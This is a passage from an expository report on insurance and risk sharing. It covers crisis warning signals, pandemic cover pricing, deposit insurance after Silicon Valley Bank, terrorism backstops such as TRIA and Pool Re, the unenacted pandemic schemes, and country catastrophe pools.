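| Warning signal | Share of crises it preceded | Share of signals followed by a crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 40% | 45% |
| Household red zone | 48% | 37% |
| Either red zone | 64% | 36% |
| Both red zones at once | 16% | 79% |
| Either yellow zone | 82% | 20% |

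The results hold up when the data end before 2008 and when the thresholds use only information available at the time, so hindsight doesn't explain them. A regulator can reasonably act on a signal that is wrong nearly two thirds of the time, because asking banks for more capital costs much less than a crisis.

An insurer would find the signal harder to use. A 7% chance over three years is about 2.4% a year, and a 40% chance is about 16%. On $10 million of cover, the expected cost would jump from about $240,000 to $1.6 million a year once a country entered the red zone. Banks with yearly policies would lose affordable cover just as they began to need it, so better forecasts can make insurance harder to buy if they are available before the contract is signed. A bank could avoid this by signing a ten-year contract before the boom, but then the insurer could not raise the price in response to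 the warning.

The warnings also show why spreading cover across countries gives limited protection. Germany was nowhere near a red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in one. When Greenwood and colleagues included that share in their estimate, Germany's chance of a crisis within three years rose to 37%, and a crisis followed in 2008.

Newer research has improved predictions for individual banks. *Failing Banks* (2025) tested forecasts of American bank failures on years left out of the model's data. The score is the chance that the model ranks a bank that fails as riskier than one that survives, so guessing scores 0.5. The best one-year forecasts scored 0.83 for 1863–1904 and about 0.9 for 1914–1928. Ranking banks this well would help an insurer charge weak banks more than strong ones, but a ranking doesn't show how many banks will fail together.

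More complex methods have had mixed results in predicting crises. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) considers machine learning promising because older models give many false alarms and handle feedback between markets poorly. Bei and Zhu (2026), in *Forecasting Financial Crises with Public Macro-Demographic Indicators*, found that simpler models could match or beat machine learning. With so few waves of crises in the data, a more flexible model can easily fit details specific to past crises instead of general patterns.

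### Why insurers charge more when experts disagree

A mistake about the probability of a loss affects every policy at once, so selling more policies doesn't reduce it. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a loss at 0.5% and another at 1.5%, an insurer that trusts them equally could base its price on 1%, but it would need more capital than if it knew the chance was 1%. For the 10,000 firms with independent fires, an insurer that knows the chance of a fire is 1% needs about $2.6 million of capital to survive a 1-in-200 year. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% for all the firms, the insurer needs about $7.8 million, even though the fires are still independent.

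Disagreement among experts adds little to the capital an insurer needs for a pandemic policy, because it already needs nearly the full sum insured, but it can still raise the price. The insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk tends to offer the lowest price and win the most customers, so a careful company charges more in case its own estimate is too low. Managers may also prefer to rely on the most pessimistic expert, since they would have to explain a ruinous loss. If two experts estimate the annual risk at 0.5% and 4%, the expected cost of $10 million of cover is $225,000 a year using the average and $400,000 using the higher estimate.

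Nguyen (2013), in *Insurability of Catastrophe Risks and Government Participation in Insurance Solutions*, argues that this extra charge can close a market by pushing the price above what any customer would pay. He treats the charge as a misjudgement of the risk, which seems too harsh because an insurer that underestimates a probability can lose money on all its policies. But he is right that the charge can prevent useful trades, especially if customers believe the more optimistic expert.

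Better models can reduce the charge. Gründl and colleagues cite an argument that pandemic cover could develop as terrorism cover did. Before September 11, 2001, insurers often included terrorism cover at no extra cost because they had no models of the risk. Afterwards they built models and began to price it. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because the American government also took on much of the largest possible loss.

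### How much better forecasts could help

The table compares estimates of how often a pandemic would trigger a payout. They are based on somewhat different definitions of a pandemic, but an insurer setting a price today would have to choose among the estimates. The last column assumes that a pandemic strikes every customer and that shareholders want a return of 8% a year on the capital behind the policies.

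| Estimate | Yearly chance | Expected cost of $10 million of cover | Price with full capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, without lockdowns | 0.5% | $48,000 | $840,000 |
| Gründl and colleagues' main assumption | 1% | $100,000 | $890,000 |
| Marani and colleagues, official deaths | 1.7% | $169,000 | $960,000 |
| Industry experts, every 30 to 40 years | 2.5% to 3.3% | $250,000 to $333,000 | $1.03 million to $1.11 million |
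| Forecast that Munich Re cites | about 4% | $400,000 | $1.17 million |

The highest expected cost is more than eight times the lowest, but the highest price is only about 40% above the lowest, because most of the price goes toward capital. Halving the return shareholders want would therefore change the price more than completely settling the scientific dispute would. Forecasts become more valuable as capital gets cheaper. If investors accepted the 3.74% margin they earned on natural disasters in mid-2026, the price would range from about $420,000 to $770,000.

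A public pool that saves over many years depends more on the probability. To cover a pandemic that costs $460 billion, it would have to collect about $2.2 billion a year if the annual probability is 1 in 209, but $18 billion if it is 4%. Better models of how infections lead to lost income could also improve parametric triggers, so that fewer firms close without a payout.

Even if an insurer knew the exact probability of a pandemic, it would still need nearly all the same capital, because many customers would still claim at once. Evidence about how many firms would close together could reduce that capital much more. If the insurer could be sure that no pandemic would close more than half of its customers, it would need only about half the capital. But the share that closes depends largely on what governments decide to close, and models predict those decisions worse than any other part of a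 pandemic.

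## How existing and proposed collective schemes divide a common loss

Banks, terrorism insurers and groups of countries have agreed in advance how to divide losses too large for one member to bear. Their schemes differ mainly in who must join, who pays first and last, and when members contribute. After a common shock, few members may be able to pay for the others, so the order of payment can determine whether a scheme pays the losses it promised to cover.

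Deposit insurance has an advantage over the other schemes, because a credible guarantee can prevent the loss it covers.

### Why a deposit guarantee may cost nothing

Banks let customers withdraw their money at any time but lend it out for years. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed why this arrangement is useful and why it can fail even if every loan is good.

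Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 and the bank lends all of it. Each $1,000 loan repays $2,000 after two years, but only $1,000 if the bank calls it in after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after a year, but nobody knows yet which ones. If each person invested alone, those 25 would get $1,000 each and the other 75 would get $2,000 each.

The bank instead promises $1,200 to anyone who withdraws after a year. If only the 25 withdraw, it calls in $30,000 of loans to pay them. The other $70,000 of loans grow to $140,000, which gives the remaining 75 people $1,867 each. A depositor with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 would prefer this to investing alone, since it insures against needing the money early.

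The weakness is that the bank has promised $1,200 to each of 100 people and can raise only $100,000 after one year.

| Depositors who withdraw after one year | What each of them gets | What each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1,200 | $1,867 |
| 50 | $1,200 | $1,600 |
| 67 | $1,200 | $1,188 |
| 80 | $1,200 | $400 |
| 84 or more | $1,200 for the first 83, and little or nothing for the rest | Nothing |

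A depositor who expects only 25 withdrawals should wait, but one who expects 67 or more should withdraw too, even without needing the money. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. In a full run the bank calls in every loan and depositors get $100,000 between them, compared with $170,000 in the ordinary case, a loss of $70,000 even though no loan has gone bad.

Now suppose the government guarantees $1,867 to everyone who waits. Nobody who can wait has a reason to withdraw, so only 25 people do, and the bank keeps all its promises without help. The government doesn't need to set money aside, because in the model it can tax people after they have withdrawn. The bank could also stop a run by halting withdrawals after the 25th, but if 35 people needed their money, ten of them would go without.

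The guarantee costs the government money if the loans go bad. If half of the remaining loans defaulted, they would bring in $70,000 and the government would owe the other $70,000. Ireland's government faced this kind of loss on a much larger scale after 2008. The guarantee also depends on depositors believing it, and in 1985 depositors in Ohio and Maryland lost confidence in the private deposit insurance funds there.

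### How insurers and central banks share the work

One of the two institutions that protect depositors in practice is the central bank, which lends to banks that have good assets but not enough cash. In the example, even if all 100 people withdrew, the bank could call in $30,000 of loans as planned and borrow the other $90,000 against loans that will repay $140,000. It would not have to call in any more loans, and the central bank would get its money back.

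Lending cannot rescue a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts, so the deposit insurer closes the bank, repays insured depositors, sells what assets it can and bears a share of the shortfall. Central banks rarely share in this loss because they lend against collateral.

In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at nearly every bank that takes them from the public. When a bank fails, its shareholders lose first, followed by its bondholders and other ordinary creditors. The FDIC's fund then shares any remaining loss with depositors who had more than $250,000 in the bank. Banks pay into the fund every quarter. If it runs low, the FDIC can charge them more and draw on a $100 billion credit line from the Treasury.

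In March 2023 the United States used deposit guarantees and emergency central bank lending together. Silicon Valley Bank announced on March 8 that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds that had fallen in value as interest rates rose. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning. Regulators closed the bank on March 10 and Signature Bank two days later. They then guaranteed all deposits at both banks, including uninsured ones, and the Federal Reserve offered every bank loans of up to a year against government bonds at face value.

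In May, the FDIC estimated that the two failures would cost its fund $18.5 billion. To recover the roughly $16 billion spent on uninsured depositors, it charged other banks 0.134% a year for two years on their uninsured deposits above $5 billion. A bank with $105 billion in uninsured deposits therefore owed $134 million a year. Ordinary premiums had to cover the rest, along with about $13 billion for First Republic Bank, which failed on May 1.

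The surviving banks could repay the fund because there were so many of them. The fund held about $128 billion at the end of 2022, or 1.3% of insured deposits. That is enough to cover a few big failures, but if much of the banking system were insolvent, the survivors could not refill the fund and the Treasury would have to pay.

Silicon Valley Bank was also close to insolvent before the run, unlike the bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model. At the end of 2022, the bonds it intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, and it had only $16 billion of equity. A full guarantee of deposits in early March 2023 would probably have prevented the run, but it would not have restored the value of the bonds. The Federal Reserve lent to other banks against the face value of their bonds, which gave them time to wait for the bonds to mature. Those loans peaked at about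 $168 billion in January 2024, partly because some banks could profit from the low interest rate. The banks repaid them in full.

A promise to replace lost income cannot stop a virus the way a guarantee can stop a bank run, although paid sick leave can help slow its spread. Pichler, Wen and Ziebarth (2020) estimated that emergency sick leave prevented about 400 confirmed Covid-19 cases per US state per day, because infected workers could afford to stay at home.

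Guarantees can also prevent the financial panic that a pandemic sets off. In spring 2020 the Federal Reserve offered to buy up to $750 billion of corporate debt. Investors soon started lending to companies again, and the Fed bought only about $14 billion. The offer helped companies borrow, but it did not reopen restaurants and other businesses that the pandemic had closed.

### One terrorism claim in the United States

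Insurers largely stopped covering terrorism after September 11, 2001, so Congress created a federal backstop in 2002. American insurers must offer terrorism cover to their business customers, who can refuse it. The government charges nothing in advance, but if it has to pay, it recovers some or all of the money through a surcharge on business policies.

Suppose a bomb destroys an office tower insured for $700 million. The tower's insurer collected $1 billion in premiums on the relevant kinds of policy the year before. The Treasury has certified the attack as terrorism, and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million that year, both of which are required for federal compensation.

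| Step | Rule | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's deductible | 20% of its premiums in the previous year | $200 million |
| Insurer's share of the rest | 20% of the remaining $500 million | $100 million |
| Federal share | 80% of the remaining $500 million | $400 million |
| Later surcharge on policyholders | 140% of the federal payment | $560 million |

The tower's owner receives the full $700 million. The insurer bears $300 million of it, and business policyholders across the country eventually pay the government $160 million more than it spent.

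After a much larger attack, taxpayers might not get all their money back. The government must recover its payments only up to the amount by which insurers' own losses fall short of a yearly threshold, close to the sum of all their deductibles. The Treasury decides how much more to recover, through a surcharge that cannot exceed 3% of premiums a year.

The programme covers losses up to $100 billion a year. Schernberg estimates the government's share at about $33 billion, which implies that insurers' deductibles total roughly $59 billion. But an attack on one city would leave many insurers with little or no loss and their deductibles unused, so the government could owe considerably more than $33 billion. Above $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more. After a $150 billion attack, policyholders would get about two thirds of their claims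 unless Congress added money.

These rules are untested because no certified attack has ever triggered the programme, as Hemenway (2026) notes in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. Industry supporters credit the programme with keeping terrorism cover available at almost no cost to taxpayers. That is true so far, but 24 years without a large certified attack are little evidence of what it would cost in the long run.

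The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House passed its version of an extension 373 to 15 in June 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The House bill also sets tighter deadlines for certifying an attack (Recamara, 2026, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*), so insurers and their customers would learn sooner who owes what. The Senate unanimously passed its own bill on September 28. Both would run until 2034, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). House leaders scheduled a vote on terrorism insurance for the week of December 7, Newsroom America reported. Insurers want a law by the end of the year because they are already negotiating policies that extend beyond 2027.

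### Pool Re and other ways to arrange the payments

Britain's pool for terrorism losses, Pool Re, collects the money beforehand. Insurers set it up in 1993, after an IRA bomb at London's Baltic Exchange led reinsurers to withdraw terrorism cover. Membership is voluntary, but members must offer terrorism cover to any customer who asks and reinsure all their eligible policies with the pool. This stops them from keeping the safe buildings and reinsuring only the ones in central London.

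After an attack, Pool Re's members pay an agreed first part of the loss. Pool Re then uses its own fund, which Schernberg puts at £7 billion, and reinsurance it has bought from private companies. If these run out, the Treasury lends the rest and Pool Re repays it from later premiums. In return, Pool Re gives the Treasury half of its premiums and a quarter of its profits. The Treasury has received more than £2 billion so far and has never had to lend, although Pool Re has paid out more than £600 million from its own money.

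Under the British scheme, owners of exposed buildings pay for their cover every year, and the state receives a fee for the risk it takes. The American scheme lets businesses keep the money until it is needed, but the government charges nothing for its valuable guarantee. Collecting the money either before or after an attack can work for terrorism, because firms outside the affected city can still pay.

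A pandemic would strain both the British and American schemes. Pool Re took more than thirty years to build its £7 billion fund, and Britain's furlough scheme cost about ten times that. In the United States, deductibles total $59 billion, or 20% of premiums, so covered premiums are about $294 billion a year. A 3% surcharge on them would raise less than $9 billion a year, and the government would need about 80 years to recover its 95% share of a $750 billion pandemic loss this way, even without interest.

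Pool Re offers one precedent for pandemic cover. After the London Bridge attack of 2017, police closed nearby Borough Market for more than a week, and many traders had no cover because their stalls were undamaged. Parliament changed the law in 2019 so that Pool Re could cover income lost without physical damage. Insurers can therefore cover a closure order that affects one district when the state backs them.

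In some schemes, the state pays first instead of private insurers. New Zealand's Natural Hazards Commission covers earthquake damage to each home up to a cap, and private insurers cover anything above it. Schernberg explains that an earthquake causes moderate damage to many houses at once, while very heavy damage affects fewer houses and is more independent from one house to the next. The state therefore covers the part of the loss that many households suffer together. A pandemic scheme could work the same way, with the state paying for the first weeks of a lockdown and private insurers covering firms that take unusually long to recover.

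The state is not always the payer of last resort. Flood Re, the British scheme for homes at high risk of flooding, has no government guarantee. If it runs out of money, it can charge all the country's home insurers an extra levy of unlimited size. Insurers can be expected to pay because most homes stay dry in any flood. After a pandemic closure, a similar levy on business insurers would fall on insurers whose customers were nearly all losing money.

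### The pandemic schemes that nobody enacted

In 2020 politicians, insurers and regulators proposed several schemes for the next pandemic. The US Pandemic Risk Insurance Act copied much of the terrorism programme, but with a far larger federal share. American insurers' trade associations responded with the Business Continuity Protection Program, under which insurers could sell and administer cover but would bear none of the loss. The insurer Chubb offered to bear a small share of the loss. French insurers proposed a compulsory scheme called CATEX. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the European Union's insurance supervisor, published options for what it called shared resilience.

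| Proposal | Who joins | Who pays first | Who pays last | When the money comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Risk Insurance Act | Insurers and firms choose | Insurers: a deductible of 5% of premiums, then 5% of further losses | Federal government, up to a total loss of $750 billion | Premiums before, taxes after |
| Business Continuity Protection Program | Firms choose | Federal government | Federal government | Premiums before, taxes after |
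| Chubb's plan | Insurers offer cover to small firms, which may decline; larger firms choose | Insurers, with a small share that grows over 20 years | Federal government | Premiums before, taxes after |
| CATEX (France) | Smaller firms with property insurance must join | Insurers and reinsurers, up to about €2 billion a year | French state | Premiums before, taxes after |
| EIOPA's options | Open, with compulsory cover as one possibility | Firms, then insurers and investors | National governments, perhaps with the EU behind them | Partly before, through a pool |

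The American bill relied on ordinary business interruption policies, which require an adjuster to work out what each firm has lost. The insurers' trade associations instead proposed paying up to 80% of a firm's wages and running costs for three months after the president declared an emergency. A restaurant with $70,000 of such costs a month would get up to $168,000. If it stayed closed for five months, that would cover at most 48% of its costs, but it could have the money quickly.

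This limit gives the government only modest protection. Three months at 80% equals 2.4 months of wages, almost the same as the 2.5 months that the Paycheck Protection Program lent to nearly every small American firm, at a total of $792 billion. To be much cheaper, the scheme would have to pay only the firms that had actually closed.

Besides ways to share losses, EIOPA's options included prevention, simpler policies and triggers, and a pool covering several kinds of disaster. Such a pool can save a lot of capital. Suppose a pandemic and a worldwide cyberattack each have a 2% chance of happening in any year, and either would cost the pool the same amount. If they are independent, both strike in the same year only once in 2,500 years. A pool designed to withstand a 1-in-200 year therefore needs enough capital to cover only one of them. But that is still enough capital for a whole pandemic,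 and after paying for one the pool would have nothing left for a cyberattack until it had rebuilt its funds.

The proposals failed for different reasons. American insurers opposed the bill in Congress because it would have made them bear part of the loss, and Congress was already paying firms directly. In France, firms objected to a new compulsory premium in the middle of a recession, and the finance ministry dropped the plan in December 2020. The European Union has little tax revenue of its own, so a European layer would have depended on governments that were all borrowing heavily.

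Schernberg gives a more general explanation of why support for such schemes faded once the emergency had passed. Governments hesitate to guarantee huge sums for a scheme that would not spare them from improvising further aid. They would also have to pay its running costs every year for a benefit that may not come for decades. Public relief in 2020 also persuaded many firms that they didn't need insurance. These reasons don't prove that a scheme would be worse than improvised relief.

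During the pandemic, the European Union set up a collective scheme called SURE, under which it borrowed on financial markets and lent €98.4 billion to 19 member countries, mainly to pay for furlough. All the member countries together guaranteed €25 billion of the loans. SURE shares the risk of default and gives weaker countries a lower interest rate, but each borrower must repay what it received and so still bears its own pandemic loss. Governments found this much easier to agree on than sharing the loss itself.

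The insurance industry has also lowered its ambitions. In her 2026 report for the Geneva Association, Schernberg suggests that a pandemic scheme could at best give firms, particularly small ones, a limited amount of cash quickly and for a short time. Insurers would distribute the money and carry a small share of the risk, typically 0–5% in existing proposals and perhaps 10% after two decades of saving. The main benefit would be to replace chaotic relief with rules that firms knew in advance. This case for a scheme is more realistic than the claim that insurers would relieve taxpayers of the cost, but somebody would first have to check that insurers can process millions of claims within weeks.

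### Pools of countries

A small country can lose a large part of its yearly output in one storm, and foreign aid often arrives late. Groups of countries have therefore set up pools that sell their governments parametric cover, keep a joint reserve and buy reinsurance for the largest losses. The four pools serve Africa, the Caribbean and Central America, the Pacific, and Southeast Asia. CCRIF (2025), the Caribbean and Central American pool, reports that they received a joint grant of €4.7 million in April 2025 to work together more closely.

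Suppose ten countries each have a 2% chance a year of a storm that costs $100 million. A country on its own needs $100 million to cover its losses in a 1-in-200 year. If the storms are independent, three or more strike in the same year less than once in a thousand years, so a pool of all ten countries needs only $200 million to meet the same standard. The table compares these storms with a pandemic that has the same 2% chance but strikes all ten countries together, assuming that capital costs 8% a year.

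| | Money needed for all ten countries | Yearly price per country | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country on its own | $1 billion | $9.8 million | 4.9 |
| Pool, independent storms | $200 million | $3.4 million | 1.7 |
| Pool, one pandemic in every country | $1 billion | $9.8 million | 4.9 |

Real storms are not fully independent, because one hurricane can cross several islands. Ciullo, Strobl and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing countries' financial resilience through global catastrophe risk pooling*, simulated 10,000 years of tropical cyclone losses. They compared each pool's expected shortfall over the worst 0.5% of years with the sum of its members' separate shortfalls. They then searched for the new members that would most reduce the pool's shortfall relative to that sum, first within the region and then worldwide. The table shows how much the pool would need for every $100 that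 its members would need separately.

| | Existing members | With the best additions from the region | With the best additions from the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean and Central American pool | $52 | $33 | $23 |
| Pacific pool | $51 | $34 | $19 |

Much of the improvement comes from relying less on one large member. In the Caribbean pool's worst years, Jamaica lost 94% as much as in its own worst years, so it gained little from pooling with its neighbours. Papua New Guinea was in almost the same position in the Pacific pool. Adding the best members from the region cut the figure to 60% for Jamaica and 9% for Papua New Guinea.

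The best pools also leave out some close neighbours. Saint Martin and Sint Maarten share an island, their worst losses have a correlation of 0.95, and neither belongs to the best regional pool. Governments may find this hard to accept, because countries usually form pools to help their neighbours. The estimates cover only cyclones, but the existing pools also insure against other disasters, so the estimates probably understate how diversified those pools are.

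The pools remain small. The Caribbean and Central American pool increased its cover by 14.5% to $1.8 billion for the current policy year (Willard, 2026, *CCRIF lifts parametric risk pool coverage another 14.5% to $1.8bn*). When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the pool paid the government about $92 million, roughly 1% of the estimated $8.8 billion in physical damage. Payouts of this size can fund emergency services in the first weeks but not rebuilding.

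As demand has grown, the older pools have started to run short of capital. One solution is a shared reinsurer that would combine the risks of Caribbean hurricanes, African droughts and Pacific cyclones. Willard (2026) reports in *Proposal for global parametric risk pool reinsurance facility moves forward at COP31* that the Global Shield against Climate Risks partnership announced a step towards creating one at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Such a reinsurer could achieve some of the gains in the last column of the table without countries having to leave their regional pools, though governments would still have to agree on who provides the capital.

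Even a global fund can run out of money if several disasters come close together. In 2026, the broker Gallagher Re arranged a $40 million policy for a United Nations fund that pays for aid before a disaster strikes. The policy pays out when forecasts of several crises at once threaten to empty the fund, Sellers (2026) reported in *Liberty Mutual leads UN insurance backstop that pays for aid*. *Beyond parametric* describes a similar policy for the Red Cross's emergency fund. The insurers pay once the fund's grants for the year pass a threshold, up to a limit. For example, if the threshold were $30 million and the limit $20 million, the insurers would pay $15 million in a year with $45 million of grants. Both funds cover ordinary years from their own money and insure only against an unusual cluster of crises, which is much cheaper than insuring every crisis separately.

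These savings depend on disasters striking different places at different times. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling*, Nguyen, Wirjanto and Yang (2026) assume independent losses in their theory of pool design, and find that their results still hold for weakly dependent American flood losses. They measure the benefit of joining as the ratio of a member's risk afterward, including its share of the pool's risk, to its risk before. In the example with ten countries, this ratio is 0.2 for independent storms and 1 for the pandemic, so joining does not reduce a country's pandemic risk.

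A fund that insures against several crises would likewise face all of them at once in a pandemic. The United Nations appealed for $10.3 billion for its Covid-19 response in July 2020, more than 250 times the $40 million policy. Members of a pool would still save on administration and could get money quickly, but they would need almost as much capital as if each had insured alone.

Pools can work better for outbreaks that stay local. African Risk Capacity offers governments parametric cover for diseases such as Ebola and meningitis. An Ebola outbreak in one country usually leaves most other members unaffected, so the pool can diversify this risk much as it diversifies drought risk. If the money arrives early enough to help contain the outbreak, it may also prevent some of the loss. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out too slowly to do this.
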